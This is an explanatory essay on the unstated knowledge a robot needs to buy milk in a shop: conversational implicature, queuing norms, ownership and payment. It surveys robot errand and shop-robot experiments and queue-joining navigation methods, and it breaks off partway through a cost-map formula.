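# What a robot must know to run an errand to a shop: queues, ownership, cash and change

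## What does "buy a carton of milk" leave unsaid?

An errand robot is a machine that goes somewhere on a person's behalf to fetch, deliver or buy something. To buy something, it needs to know more than how to find its way and grip the goods. It also needs to know who goes next, which things a customer may handle, what money to offer and how much change to expect. Adults know all this so well that they almost never state it. Engineers are interested in such knowledge because they want machines that can act among people. Philosophers and linguists have long studied it for its own sake, asking how listeners understand more than they hear and what makes a piece of paper count as money.

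A small example shows most of the difficulties. A person (the sender) hands a robot a $10 bill and asks it to buy a carton of milk. The shop charges $3.47 for the milk, with no sales tax. Three people are standing near the till, and one of them may not be in line.

### From the front door and back

The sender has not named a shop. A human helper would probably walk to the nearest open shop that sells milk, and would nearly always be right. The shelf there has whole milk, skimmed milk, lactose-free milk, and chocolate milk in a small carton with a straw. Any of these, even a carton that goes off tonight, would satisfy the request as worded.

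The instruction also leaves out a price limit. Few people would object to paying $3.47. If the only carton left cost $9.80, the robot could still buy it with the $10 bill, but many senders would wish it hadn't. The sender has probably never decided exactly what price is too high. Davis, in *Automating Common Sense*, a textbook chapter on everyday reasoning in artificial intelligence (AI), discusses similarly vague words, such as "bald" and "heap", which have clear cases on either side but no exact boundary. He suggests treating such a word as if it had an exact boundary that nobody happens to know. He thinks this is wrong as a theory but good enough for many practical purposes. A robot built that way would buy at $3.47, refuse at $9.80, and have a reason to check with the sender at some prices in between.

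The instruction doesn't say that the robot may take a carton off the shelf, read the date and put it back, but must leave alone the carton in another customer's basket, even if it is the same product and closer. It also doesn't say how to tell who is in the queue. Suppose two people at the till are facing the clerk, and a third stands a little to one side, looking at her phone. If she is waiting, the robot should stand behind her. If she has only come along with one of the others, a robot that waits for her to move up will wait needlessly and hold up anyone behind it.

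When its turn comes, the robot has to hand over the whole $10 bill, expect $6.53 in change and carry the change home. The sender mentioned none of this, and also didn't say what to do if the shop has run out of milk. The robot might try another shop, bring oat milk, or come home with the $10. The best choice depends on whether the milk was for a baby, a cake or tomorrow's coffee, which the sender didn't say either.

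The request leaves out three kinds of knowledge: what the sender meant, what other people in the shop expect, and what counts as a completed purchase. A robot can have any one of these without the others.

### What the sender meant

Programmers have a joke about someone who takes a request literally. In *A Carton of Milk and Eggs Joke*, a Dartmouth folklore page, a woman asks her husband, a computer scientist, to buy a carton of milk and, if they have eggs, to buy six. He comes home with six cartons of milk, because they had eggs. In other versions the number is a dozen. The engineer in Dartmouth's *A Pint of Milk and a Dozen Eggs* (2019) brings back twelve pints, while a programmer in another Dartmouth version brings back 13 gallons, having added the dozen to the gallon his wife asked for first. Even a literal listener has to choose whether the second number replaces the first or adds to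 it, because the wife doesn't say.

The husband is otherwise a capable shopper. He found the shop, presumably waited his turn, and paid. A robot could also go wrong at any of those steps.

Hardly anyone makes his mistake in earnest, and explanations of why usually start with the philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) credits him with the first philosophical analysis of what hearers work out from the way a speaker puts something. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. Each party assumes that the other is contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and set out its maxims under four heads. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and (he was less sure of this part) no more. Under Quality,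 they should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for. Under Relation, they should be relevant, and under Manner, they should be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers can rely on these assumptions to convey things that their sentences do not mean. Grice called these things implicatures. In one of his examples, a driver says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell. So the driver takes that to be part of the message, although no word in the reply means "open". Pragmatics is the study of how people use context and purpose to understand more than the literal words.

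The same reasoning applies to the eggs. Whether a shop has eggs doesn't affect how much milk a household needs, so the wife's condition would be irrelevant on the husband's reading. On the ordinary reading, she needs the condition because nobody can buy eggs from a shop that has none.

Grice stated his maxims for exchanges of information, but he noted that the scheme needed widening to cover directing the actions of others, as the sender is doing. He also thought that the same expectations govern practical help. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt, and a cook who is mixing a cake does not expect a good book. By the same standard, the sender expects one carton of drinkable milk, reasonably soon.

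This also explains why senders say so little. Grice pointed out that unnecessary information can mislead, because hearers look for the point of it. If the sender said "buy a carton of milk, and make sure you pay for it", a human helper would wonder why the sender thought he might not pay.

According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the Cooperative Principle and its maxims, the context, and other background knowledge. The hearer also relies on the fact, or at least the assumption, that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. This last assumption is the most likely to fail with a robot. The sender leaves out "from a shop that is open" because any adult would fill it in, but a robot may not, and the sender can't easily tell which unstated details it will miss.

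Most of this background knowledge is what AI researchers call common sense, the everyday knowledge that people assume others have and so rarely state. Davis describes it as the knowledge of the world that every schoolchild has, and the methods for drawing obvious conclusions from it. He warns that people overlook how much of it there is because it is obvious to them. His example is a passage from Beatrix Potter in which Peter Rabbit does not eat, says he would like to go home, and drops half the onions. A five-year-old follows this easily, but doing so takes some grasp of quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans, needs and communication.

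Davis also distinguishes incompleteness from uncertainty in everyday knowledge. A person who puts a kettle on does not know how soon it will boil (incompleteness) and cannot be sure that it will boil at all, since the stove may be broken (uncertainty). Similarly, a robot sent to buy milk does not know how many cartons are on the shelf and cannot be sure that the shop has not closed early.

Grice's theory is less help to someone building the robot than one might hope. He accepted that hearers often grasp an implicature by intuition, and required only that an argument could replace the intuition. That is a standard for justifying an interpretation, and it doesn't explain how a hearer finds one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find the maxims too sketchy to explain many of the phenomena, while others, including Wilson and Sperber, want to derive them from a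 more general theory of relevance. Grice found the questions behind "be relevant" exceedingly difficult. An engineer who gave a robot that maxim would still have to specify everything that makes one fact about a shop relevant and another not.

In some cases there may also be no single answer. Grice accepted that several different suppositions might each make sense of a remark, and that the list of them might be open-ended, in which case what the speaker implies is equally indefinite. "A carton of milk" could well be like this. The sender may have had whole milk in mind, or only something that will do for coffee.

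### What other people expect

A robot could understand the sender perfectly and still not know whether a woman in the shop with a phone is in line. The sender is at home and cannot tell the robot.

The sender also cannot excuse the robot from waiting in line. Grice observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature, something implied but not said, by adding a few words. The sender can do this by adding "any milk will do" or "put the change in the charity box." The sender may also say "don't bother waiting in line" and mean it, but the people in line will object just as they would have otherwise.

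They would be enforcing a norm, a rule of behaviour that people expect one another to follow and may enforce by objecting. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, finds a common core in how the social sciences use the word: a group approves or disapproves of some behaviour and backs this up with sanctions. For social norms, unlike laws, the sanctions are informal, such as ridicule, shaming and ostracism. Social norms are often unspoken and much less specific than laws, which set out whom they bind and under what conditions. A robot therefore cannot expect to find the rule about the woman with the phone posted in the shop.

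Bicchieri adds that people follow social norms on the condition that others do too. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but nobody accepts "everyone else did it" as an excuse for murder. If the customers at a counter crowd forward and catch the clerk's eye, a robot that waits at the back is following a queuing norm that nobody else there follows. She also holds that people apply the norms they have learned to similar cases as default rules, which hold unless there is a known reason for an exception. Listing the exceptions is a separate problem.

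Norms are easy to confuse with conventions. A convention is one of several workable ways of doing something, which people follow because others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives eating and sleeping as examples of things everybody does that are not conventions. Driving on the right in the United States is a convention, because driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. In a shop, the side of the till on which people queue is a convention, while the rule against pushing in is a norm. Many conventions are also norms, because people object when someone breaks them, for example by standing on the wrong side of the till.

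In the dominant account of convention, published in 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. *Convention for One* (2026) disputes the need for a group and argues that a single person can have conventions too, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. If that is right, a sender who always buys the same brand just to keep the refrigerator predictable may have a private convention about what "milk" is, which a robot could miss even if it knew the habits of every shop in town.

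### What counts as a purchase

If the robot pushes in and the clerk serves it anyway, it has still bought the milk, though rudely, but if it waits its turn and then walks out without paying, it has not bought anything.

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive rules. Regulative rules govern an activity that can exist without them. For example, people can drive without a rule about which side of the road to use. Constitutive rules create the activity, so a person who ignores most of the rules of chess is not playing chess. These rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A certain position counts as checkmate in chess, and bills issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States.

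Searle's best-known illustration is a visit to a café in Paris. He orders a beer, the waiter brings it, he drinks it, leaves some money on the table and goes. He says the scene depends on a "huge, invisible ontology", where ontology is the philosopher's word for what exists. The beer belonged to the restaurant that employs the waiter, not to the waiter who handed it over. The customer owes the listed price even if he never looks at the list. The owner runs the place under a licence from the French government, and Searle may sit there only because he entered the country legally. No description in physics or chemistry would capture any of this, although the waiter, the beer and the coins are physical things.

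Searle distinguishes institutional facts, which exist only within human institutions, from brute facts, such as the snow near the top of Mount Everest. In the milk errand, the weight of the carton and the width of the shop door are brute facts. The institutional facts include that the shop owns the milk, that the bill is worth $10, and that a sale has taken place. These hold only because people recognise them. When the clerk takes the money, the carton's owner changes, but its shape and weight stay the same.

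The context in Searle's formula is easy to overlook. In his café, leaving money on the table and walking out counts as paying. A robot that leaves $10 on an unattended shop counter and walks out with the milk makes much the same movements, but it is far from clear that it has bought anything, since nobody from the shop has agreed to a sale.

The rules that don't concern payment may not all be regulative. Standing behind the last person counts as joining the line, which fits Searle's formula for constitutive rules rather well. He concedes that his early account of the distinction does not go far enough, and he asks, without yet answering, whether cocktail parties have constitutive rules. For the errand, it is enough to know that a purchase still stands if the robot breaks the rule about turns, but not if it breaks the rule about payment.

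The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aristotle and Hume, who both treated money as a matter of convention. Searle reserves that word for what is arbitrary. In chess, he counts winning by checkmate as a rule and making the king taller than a pawn as a convention. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a $10 bill could have had a different colour and size, and people could have used something else as money, but getting milk without any payment would not be another way of buying it.

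Handling the change requires all three kinds of knowledge. The clerk owes the robot $6.53 because of what it means to sell something for $3.47. Customers and clerks have expectations about how the clerk hands back the money and how long anyone may stand there counting it. The robot should take the money home because it belongs to the sender, who gave no sign of wanting to give it away.

### What a camera can record

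A robot's camera cannot record ownership, because ownership reflects no light. It can record the signs that people attach to institutional facts, such as the price label, the numeral on the bill and the printed receipt. Searle has argued that institutional facts would stay invisible if people did not represent them publicly in linguistic symbols, an argument that Tieffenbach examines and rejects. Whoever is right about institutions in general, shops are full of such symbols, and a robot that can read them can learn a great deal from them.

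They are still only evidence, though, and can mislead. A label may be under the wrong product. A good copy of a $10 bill may look the same as a real one in the image, because on Searle's formula the real one is money partly by virtue of being issued by the Bureau, which is a fact about its history. People rely on the same kind of evidence, mostly without noticing. Searle remarks that children learn to see dollar bills directly as dollar bills, and that seeing them as cellulose fibres with green and gray stains takes an effort of abstraction.

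Two kinds of AI model are relevant to whether a robot can do something similar. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a picture of the till and asked who is next, it might answer that it is the man in the green coat. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Given "put the carton on the counter", it outputs a series of commands to the arm and gripper. Neither model receives ownership or a place in line as an input, so it would have to infer them from how things look and from what its training examples contain about how people write and behave. Such inferences can be useful without being certain. When people see a car coming down the street, to take an example from Davis, they infer that it has a driver. They are not certain of this, but they could hardly cross the road sensibly without assuming it.

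## Has a robot ever bought anything in a shop?

At least one robot has, if carrying someone's money to a counter and coming back with the goods counts as buying. In 2013 three researchers at Stanford University presented a robot that fetched coffee from a campus café. Their account is detailed enough to show what the robot did itself and what people did for it.

### The coffee run

Pratkanis, Leeper and Salisbury, in *Replacing the Office Intern*, wanted a robot to buy a drink in a building that nobody had altered for it. They used Willow Garage's PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, a simple gripper on each, laser scanners, and cameras on its head and forearms. The sender put money and a written order in a small plastic bag and handed the bag to the robot.

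The café, a Peet's on the third floor of Stanford's Clark Center, was five doors and an elevator away from the sender, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Challenge at Hand* (2014). Leeper's page about his own projects, *Research*, gives the starting point as the first floor. The robot had a separate flat map for each part of the journey. The researchers linked the maps at doors, hallway openings and the elevator, and a standard shortest-path method (Dijkstra's algorithm) found the route through the links.

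The doors were heavy and mostly glass, and springs pulled them shut. The robot's lasers passed through the glass, and its arm was too weak to pull the doors open. To find a handle, it moved its gripper forward until it touched the door, then left until it bumped into something. It then held on and spun its whole body, using its strong wheeled base to pull the door open. It wedged itself against the edge of the door and drove through sideways. For safety, the researchers did not let it share the elevator with people. If someone was inside, it backed out and called the elevator again. It also read the floor sign before getting out, in case someone on another floor had called the elevator there.

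In the café, the robot drove through a series of positions that the researchers had stored in advance, along the path where customers usually line up. At the front, it gave the bag to the employee behind the counter. The plan was for the employee to take the payment, put the cup and the change in the bag, and hand it back. The robot then put the cup in a holder on its shoulder and went home the way it had come.

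Taking objects from people turned out to be harder for the robot than giving them. The researchers first had the robot detect a handover from the force on its arm. This worked when people took something from it, because they pulled until it let go. People giving something are much gentler and often avoid touching the gripper, so they found the robot frustrating. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Teaching a Robot to Fetch a Cup of Coffee Matters* (2013) compares this to handing someone a glass of water, when the giver holds it out and waits for the other person to grasp it. The researchers switched to the forearm camera. The robot took a picture when its gripper was ready, compared later pictures with it, and closed the gripper when the view changed enough. If it closed on nothing, it tried again.

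One complete run took 2,835 seconds, or just over 47 minutes. Driving took 1,165 seconds, and finding, lining up with and getting through doors took 841. The elevator took 447 seconds, partly because it was busy on other floors and the robot had to call it repeatedly. The robot spent 160 seconds giving and taking objects and 222 seconds waiting for people, so dealing with people took less than a seventh of the time. The published breakdown has no separate figure for standing in line.

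The robot ran into many problems along the way. People and carts blocked the route, and it drove around them or waited. When it missed an elevator button and nothing happened within 30 seconds, it pressed again. Somebody opened a door and let go of it while the robot was lining up, so the robot waited for its sensor readings to settle. Once, the employee did not push the cup far enough into the gripper, and the gripper slipped off. The robot detected that it was holding nothing and asked the employee to try again. Pratkanis and colleagues credit this checking and retrying for the robot's reliability, since its individual parts often failed.

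The paper reports three successful tests of the whole system, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the robot succeeded five times in a row. The researchers may have run more tests after writing the paper, but neither account explains the difference. Both numbers are small. A robot that failed on half its trips would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row and a one-in-32 chance of succeeding five times.

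### Who supplied the knowledge?

Pratkanis and colleagues write that the robot had no human help apart from its dealings with the sender and the café's employees. This is a strong claim about doors and elevators but a weaker one about the purchase, because most of what the robot needed to know about shopping came from those people or from the programmers.

| What someone had to know | Who supplied it | How |
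|---|---|---|
| Which shop to go to | Programmers | They stored the counter's location |
| Which drink to buy | Sender | Written order in the bag |
| That customers wait in line, and where | Programmers | Fixed series of positions |
| How much money to bring | Sender | Cash in the bag |
| What the drink cost and how much change was due | Employee | Took payment and returned the rest |
| That the change should go back to the sender | Programmers | Their plan put it in the returning bag |
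| How people give and take objects | Programmers | They changed the handover method after a failed attempt |
| Whether the robot was holding the cup | Robot | It checked its gripper and asked for another try |

The researchers mention the bag as protection against spills, but it also meant that the robot never had to pick up a coin, recognise a bill or know a price. Suppose the sender in the milk errand put the $10 bill and a note in a bag like this one. An honest and careful clerk would put back $6.53. If the clerk put back $5.53 by mistake, the robot would carry that home too, because the published procedure doesn't have it look at the money.

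The stored positions are a similar shortcut. They work if the line forms where it usually does, but they don't show who is in it. The published method also has no way to distinguish a waiting customer from any other obstacle. On the rest of the route, the robot went around people or waited for them to move. Beside a till, either response could be wrong, as with the woman looking at her phone.

A robot also has fewer decisions to make at a coffee counter than in a grocery shop. The drinks are behind the counter, so it never has to decide what it may pick up. The shop had agreed to the visit, and the researchers thank four people at Peet's for letting the robot in.

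The demonstration was still honest. IEEE Spectrum describes the coffee as incidental, and the four contributions listed in the paper are about maps, doors, elevators and passing objects. The researchers left the building as it was but replaced the usual way of ordering and paying with one that required very little of the robot, much as someone might give a small child a purse and a note for the shopkeeper.

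Carnegie Mellon University's Xavier queued for coffee and asked to have the coffee put on its tab, so it carried no money. In 2011 researchers from the University of Tokyo and the Technical University of Munich told a PR2 to bring a sandwich, without telling it where to find one. The robot's database classed a sandwich as food and linked food with kitchens and restaurants. According to Popular Science's *With Semantic Search, PR2 Robot Can Plan Its Own Sandwich-Hunting Mission* (2011), the robot looked in the refrigerator first, found no sandwich, and took the elevator to keep looking.

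Unlike the Stanford robot, that robot had to work out where to go from general facts. IEEE Spectrum's *PR2 Can Now Fetch You a Sandwich from Subway* reports that it then ordered at a Subway in another building, entirely autonomously. But Science Space & Robots' *PR2 Robot Fetches Sandwich From Subway* (2011) remarks that the PR2 did not appear to pay. This is one viewer's impression of a video, but if it is right, the robot collected the sandwich without buying it.

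### A customer on a screen

A robot made by the California company Anybots seems at first to have been a much better customer, since it needed no written order. Foodbeast's *Robot Orders a Scone at Coffee Shop in Mountain View, CA* reports that it rolled into Red Rock Coffee, ordered a scone, told the barista to keep the change and left.

The machine was a telepresence robot, which lets a person see, speak and move around in a place where they are not present. Uproxx reports that the person controlling it dealt with the staff through its display screen. The operator of such a robot can be far away. Journalists at Scientific American, for example, test-drove an Anybots robot at the company's facility in Mountain View from their office in New York. So a person understood the barista and decided to leave the change, while the robot provided a physical presence. The robot was slow, and the video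 of the visit lasts almost five minutes.

A machine can easily produce the words "Keep the change", but it is harder for it to be entitled to say them. A customer who says them is giving away her own change, whereas an autonomous robot on the milk errand would be giving away the sender's.

A video of a robot in a shop is weak evidence of what the robot can do alone, because remote control is still common. GMA News reports that a member of the team behind Schotti, a robot assistant in a German home improvement store, still controls much of its movement remotely. People also guide robots to train them. The Star's *Mr. Robot comes to town* (2026) describes teams in virtual reality gear who repeatedly steer robotic arms through picking up canned drinks and moving them to another rack. After training, the robot may need no operator for that movement.

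### Robots behind the counter

Most of the shop robots in the news in 2025 and 2026 sell things. In August 2025 the Chinese company Galbot opened a kiosk in Beijing where a two-armed robot, the G1, fetches goods for customers. Wilkins, in *China Opens Bodega Entirely Run by Robot*, quotes a promotional video's claims of thousands of customers a day and "zero teleoperation", meaning that nobody steers the robot remotely. Wilkins noticed that the robot moves rather slowly and thought an advanced vending machine could arguably do the job as well. Galbot's chief executive named speed and natural conversation as the two main challenges.

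Galbot had three stores in Hong Kong by early September 2026, according to The Standard's *Mainland embodied AI firm Galbot opens first autonomous retail stores in HK*, and again said they ran without remote operation. Before the first one opened, *A New Store in Hong Kong Has No Human Employees* (Landymore, 2026) reported Galbot's own projection that the novelty would raise foot traffic in the area by up to 40 percent. Nobody outside the company seems to have published how often the robots fail or need help.

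In Hong Kong's robot-run shops, customers say what they want or choose it on a tablet, and pay with a QR code or at a terminal, according to Dnes.bg's *Появиха се първите магазини в Хонконг, управлявани изцяло от роботи*. The robot takes the product off the shelf and hands it over. The Zambian Observer's *Chinese Company Deploys Humanoid Robots to Run Convenience Stores* describes Galbot stores of about nine square metres, where the customer pays before the robot fetches anything. Zerith Robotics built a slightly larger store in the Chinese city of Hefei, where customers ask for a product aloud and the robot delivers it at a pickup window, according to People's Daily Online's *In E China's Hefei, robots break out of the exhibition hall* (2026).

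This arrangement removes most of the difficulties in the milk errand before the robot moves. The customer has to choose between whole and skimmed milk on a screen. An electronic payment can be for exactly $3.47, with no bill to recognise or change to count. The robot reaches for the goods, so customers have no reason to take a carton from the wrong place. The software can also record which order came first, but people may still have to decide among themselves who uses the screen next, as the crowds Wilkins describes lining up at the Beijing kiosk presumably did.

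A vending machine is the extreme case. It sells drinks perfectly well without any social knowledge, because its designers have left it nothing to judge. A robot clerk in a shop of this kind may be very good at the difficult tasks of recognising and gripping bottles, but its success is little evidence of whether it could be a customer somewhere else. The sender's robot would have an easier time in such a shop if it could work the screen, but its $10 bill would probably be no use there.

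In April 2026, a convenience store in Beijing's Haidian District used a robot to greet customers, answer questions and deliver goods. Photographs in People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robot deployed in convenience store in Beijing* (2026) show customers ordering on a tablet and human staff working beside the robot.

The most detailed figures come from a trial that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot broadcast live on 2 and 3 November 2026. Six of its G2 robots, which have arms and a wheeled base, worked in an operating convenience store in Shanghai over a 24-hour period. By AgiBot's count they completed 1,730 tasks. Chip.pl's *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu* (2026) gives the breakdown:

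- 683 occasions of greeting or serving customers
- 369 products fetched or delivered
- 277 jobs restocking or checking shelves
- 147 coffees
- 128 table cleanings
- 126 breakfast orders

Greeting and serving made up 39.5% of the total, and Chip.pl points out that a greeting is hardly comparable to picking up a product. The total averages about 12 tasks per robot per hour, but Chip.pl warns against using this as a measure of productivity because AgiBot did not disclose how long each robot worked. One of the six robots was in charge of the till and hot food, but the list has no separate entry for payments. Any payments it took may be among the 683.

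The organisers deliberately made some of the work awkward by mixing ordinary and sugar-free cola, rearranging the chewing gum and blocking the aisles with people and boxes. Four robots passed the company's own assessment and two failed. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that the robot assigned to patrol the shelves showed too little initiative in checking and refilling them, and could not keep up with sales. The cleaning robot came across a full trash can during the night, left its route and ended up outside the store. The shelf robot's failure resembles the problem of the unstated instruction, because a shop would expect a human shelf stacker to notice a gap without being told.

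It is hard to say how much of the work the robots did unaided. They worked alongside staff, and AgiBot did not reveal how often operators had to step in, according to the Russian news report *Гуманоидные роботы AgiBot G2 целый день работали в круглосуточном магазине*. Qubit, in *Hat robotból ketten kidőltek egy 24 órás bolti műszak végére* (2026), regards the event mainly as good advertising for the manufacturer, not a serious experiment. That seems fair, although a company that only wanted advertising might have reported that all six robots passed.

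The Chinese supermarket company Hongqi Chain started developing a robotic sales system in 2025. In July 2026 it announced that it planned to stop, because the system had not reached the standard for large-scale commercial use, as Yicai's *红旗连锁：拟终止机器人无人售货系统研发* (2026) reports. The company also cited the return on its investment.

### Is any robot a customer now?

There appears to be no published account of a robot acting as a customer in an ordinary shop in 2025 or 2026, whether autonomously or under remote control, though somebody may well have tried it without documenting it. The closest stories are about a Unitree G1, a walking robot 132 centimetres tall that became famous in Poland as Edward Warchocki.

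A video from the village of Rataje shows the robot returning from a shop with a bag of groceries and a bottle, pretending to drink at a pedestrian crossing. Spider's Web's *Ktoś kupił robota w cenie auta i zaczepia ludzi* (2026) reports that the robot moves independently but describes no purchase. Even if it does walk without help, that doesn't show it can choose groceries and pay for them. Telepolis' *Edward Warchocki to ściemniacz. Nie dajcie się nabrać na kocie ruchy* lists shopping among the robot's many public stunts and describes the whole project as entertainment. The G1 can handle objects weighing up to two kilograms, so it could probably carry a litre of milk home.

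## How does a robot find its place in a queue?

The Stanford robot reached the café counter through waiting positions that its programmers had stored. A robot without such positions must work out who is waiting and who goes next. A queue is the order in which people are entitled to be served. It exists as long as the people waiting more or less agree on it, whether or not they stand in that order. The robot's camera usually records a row of people near a counter, but that row is only evidence of the order.

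### Queues with and without lines

A shop that hands out numbered tickets serves customers in the order of their numbers, even if they sit down or happen to form a row. A robot that stood at the end of the row without taking a ticket would never get a turn.

When one line serves several tills, the person at the front goes to the next free till. A robot that checked only the nearest till might detect one customer paying and nobody behind him, because the line might be several metres away. If the robot moved into the empty space, the people in the line would say it had pushed in.

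A crowded bar may have no line. Each new customer can notice who is already waiting and let those people order first. If everyone does this, the bar staff serve people in the order they arrived, without anyone needing to know the complete order.

A robot could use the same procedure at a till. On arrival, it would list everyone waiting. It would cross people off as they paid or left, and go to the counter when the list was empty. This works for a straight line, a curved one or a loose crowd, but only if the list is right.

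If someone is holding a place for another person, the robot's list of who is in the queue will be wrong. Suppose a man asks the woman behind him to keep his place while he fetches some butter, and the robot arrives before he gets back. He still has a claim to his place, but when he returns he looks like someone pushing in, although the woman knows he isn't. In some shops, but not all, a basket on the floor can hold a place in the same way.

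The rule is less clear when someone steps away without a word. He probably keeps his place if he turns round to take chewing gum off a rack, and loses it if he spends ten minutes in the car park. In cases between these, the people behind him may disagree about whether he still has a claim, and then the queue has no definite order until they settle it.

People also change the order on purpose. A customer with a full trolley may wave someone with only a carton of milk ahead of her. The people behind her also move back a place without having agreed to it, though few will mind about one carton. A robot could easily receive such an offer, and would have to recognise the wave as an offer and not as a request to go away.

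The definition fits all these cases, though local custom determines what creates a claim and what ends it. In the milk errand, the two people facing the clerk clearly belong on the robot's list, but it's unclear whether the woman with the phone does. If the robot wrongly leaves her off, it will push in front of her, which is ruder than waiting for her needlessly.

### How people defend the order

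Nobody can go to court over a place in a queue, so a claim to one holds only as far as the other people in the line respect it. The social psychologist Leon Mann studied people who queued overnight for football tickets in Melbourne, and his *Queue Culture* (1969) describes the line as a small social system with its own rules. Friends took turns holding a place, and people marked their places with boxes and other belongings, but there were limits to how long anyone could stay away. When somebody tried to push in, the crowd was much more likely to jeer than to use force, which fits Bicchieri's description of social norms as rules with informal sanctions.

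According to *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, early research had found people strangely reluctant to challenge queue jumpers, but it was not a properly designed experiment. Stanley Milgram and his colleagues set out to run one, and published the results in 1986.

The researchers' assistants pushed into 129 queues at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. The assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and stayed for a minute unless someone objected. In some queues two assistants pushed in together. In some, one or two more assistants already stood behind the gap, posing as ordinary customers, and did nothing, so the nearest real customer was a place or two further back.

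When no assistants stood behind the gap, people objected to a single intruder in 54% of the queues and to a pair in 91%. When two passive assistants stood behind a single intruder, people objected in 5%. Some people only gave the intruder a dirty look, while others spoke up. In about one queue in ten, someone took physical action, such as tugging the intruder's sleeve or pushing him.

A wish to save time does not seem to explain the fall to 5%, because every customer behind the gap loses the same amount. Jarrett (2008) makes this point about Milgram's results in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, noting that people were far more likely to react to someone who pushed in right in front of them than to someone several places ahead. Perhaps people think objecting is the job of whoever stands directly behind the gap. If that person says nothing, the others may assume that the newcomer is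 a friend or is returning to a held place.

In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) asked fans waiting overnight for good places at a concert to respond to stories about people pushing in. Jarrett reports that the fans were as upset about someone who pushed in behind them as about someone who pushed in ahead. A person who pushes in behind them doesn't delay them, so the fans must have cared about the order itself and not only about their own wait. Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco conclude that norms of procedural justice, meaning first come, first served, influence the queue. Their results are compatible with Milgram's, because the fans reported how they would feel, while his assistants counted what people did, and many people who mind apparently say nothing.

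This is a problem if a robot relies on complaints to learn whether it is in the right place. If people treated it as they treated Milgram's single intruder, almost half of its mistakes would draw no complaint. People might complain more readily to a robot than to a stranger who could answer back, or they might not bother to complain to a machine at all. We can't tell which from Milgram's experiment.

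### Xavier stands in line

Nakauchi and Simmons (2000), in *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, wanted Xavier, a Carnegie Mellon robot, to buy coffee even when people were already waiting. Xavier had no stored positions for the line, so it had to find the end wherever that was.

Nakauchi and Simmons began by measuring the size of people's personal space, the area around the body that they do not like others to enter, while they were forming lines. A robot that stops too close makes the person ahead uncomfortable, but if it stops too far back, it doesn't appear to be queuing, and the next customer may step into the gap. The researchers also used the measurement to model a line as a chain of people, each standing about this distance behind the person in front.

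Xavier then used stereo vision to detect the people and estimate which way they were facing. In stereo vision, two cameras view the scene from slightly different positions, and a computer uses the shift between the two images to calculate how far away each thing is. The direction people face matters because two people standing a metre apart may be one behind the other in a queue or face to face in conversation.

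Next, Xavier searched for the end of the line. After finding one person in the line, it looked for another where the model predicted one, and repeated this until there was nobody further back. *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge, 2024) describes this as a series of intermediate destinations, whose number depends on how many people are in the queue. Xavier then stood behind the last person, moved up whenever that person did, and ordered when it reached the front.

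Nakauchi and Simmons report that the robot could buy a cup of coffee even with people waiting for service. But a person can stand at the right distance from a queue, facing the right way, and still not be in it. The woman with the phone may be doing this, and Xavier's method can't detect it because it uses only people's positions and the directions they face.

### Finding the end of the line since then

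Most later researchers have started from ordinary navigation software, which steers a robot to a destination by a short route without hitting anything. If the destination is the front of a desk, it drives the robot straight there, past everyone waiting.

Banisetty and Feil-Seifer (2018), in *Towards a Unified Planner For Socially-Aware Navigation*, dealt with this by adding a "social goal", which in a queue is the place behind the last person. In their simulated office, the robot went to the end of the line, while the standard software took it to the front of the desk. But they had picked the waiting place by hand, so the simulation tested whether the robot could drive to the end of a queue once told where that was. Whether a person is in the queue or just talking to someone was one of the questions they left to a separate part of the system, which their group was still developing.

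In their next version, described in *Socially-Aware Navigation* (Banisetty, Forer and colleagues, 2021), the robot calculates the place itself. It fits a straight line through the people's positions and draws a circle around the last person, with a comfortable distance as the radius. The line crosses the circle at two points, and the robot heads for the one further from the desk. It balances several penalties as it moves. A person *d* metres away adds a penalty of e^(1/*d*) if *d* is 1.5 or less, which is about 2.7 at one metre and 7.4 at half a metre, so the robot keeps clear of people. Another penalty grows exponentially with distance from the social goal, which draws the robot towards the end of the line. A real robot used this method to join a line in front of a doorway.

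Suppose that on the milk errand the two customers stand one and two metres from the till, directly behind each other, and the woman with the phone stands three metres from it and 90 centimetres to the side. The best-fitting straight line through all three is *y* = 0.45*x* − 0.6, where *x* is the distance out from the till and *y* the distance to the side. If the robot joins this line 1.2 metres from the last person, it will stop about 4.1 metres out and 1.3 metres to the side. If the woman is not in the queue, it should have stopped directly behind the second customer, 3.2 metres out, which is about 1.6 metres away from where it is. The next customer to come in could reasonably think the robot was not queuing and go ahead of it.

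The formula gives a place in either case, but it doesn't determine which two or three people to put into it. Banisetty and colleagues say they assume the robot already knows what kind of situation it is in. The robot has been told that these people are queuing and only has to work out where the queue ends.

#### A barrier around the queue

Eirale and colleagues wanted the robot to recognise a queue as well. They left the standard navigation software alone and changed the map that it uses. In a cost map, the floor is a grid of small squares, and each square has a number for how undesirable it is to enter. The software looks for the route with the lowest total. For each step from one square to the next, Eirale and colleagues add up four terms:

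cost of a step = distance + cost of known walls + cost of nearby obstacles + social cost

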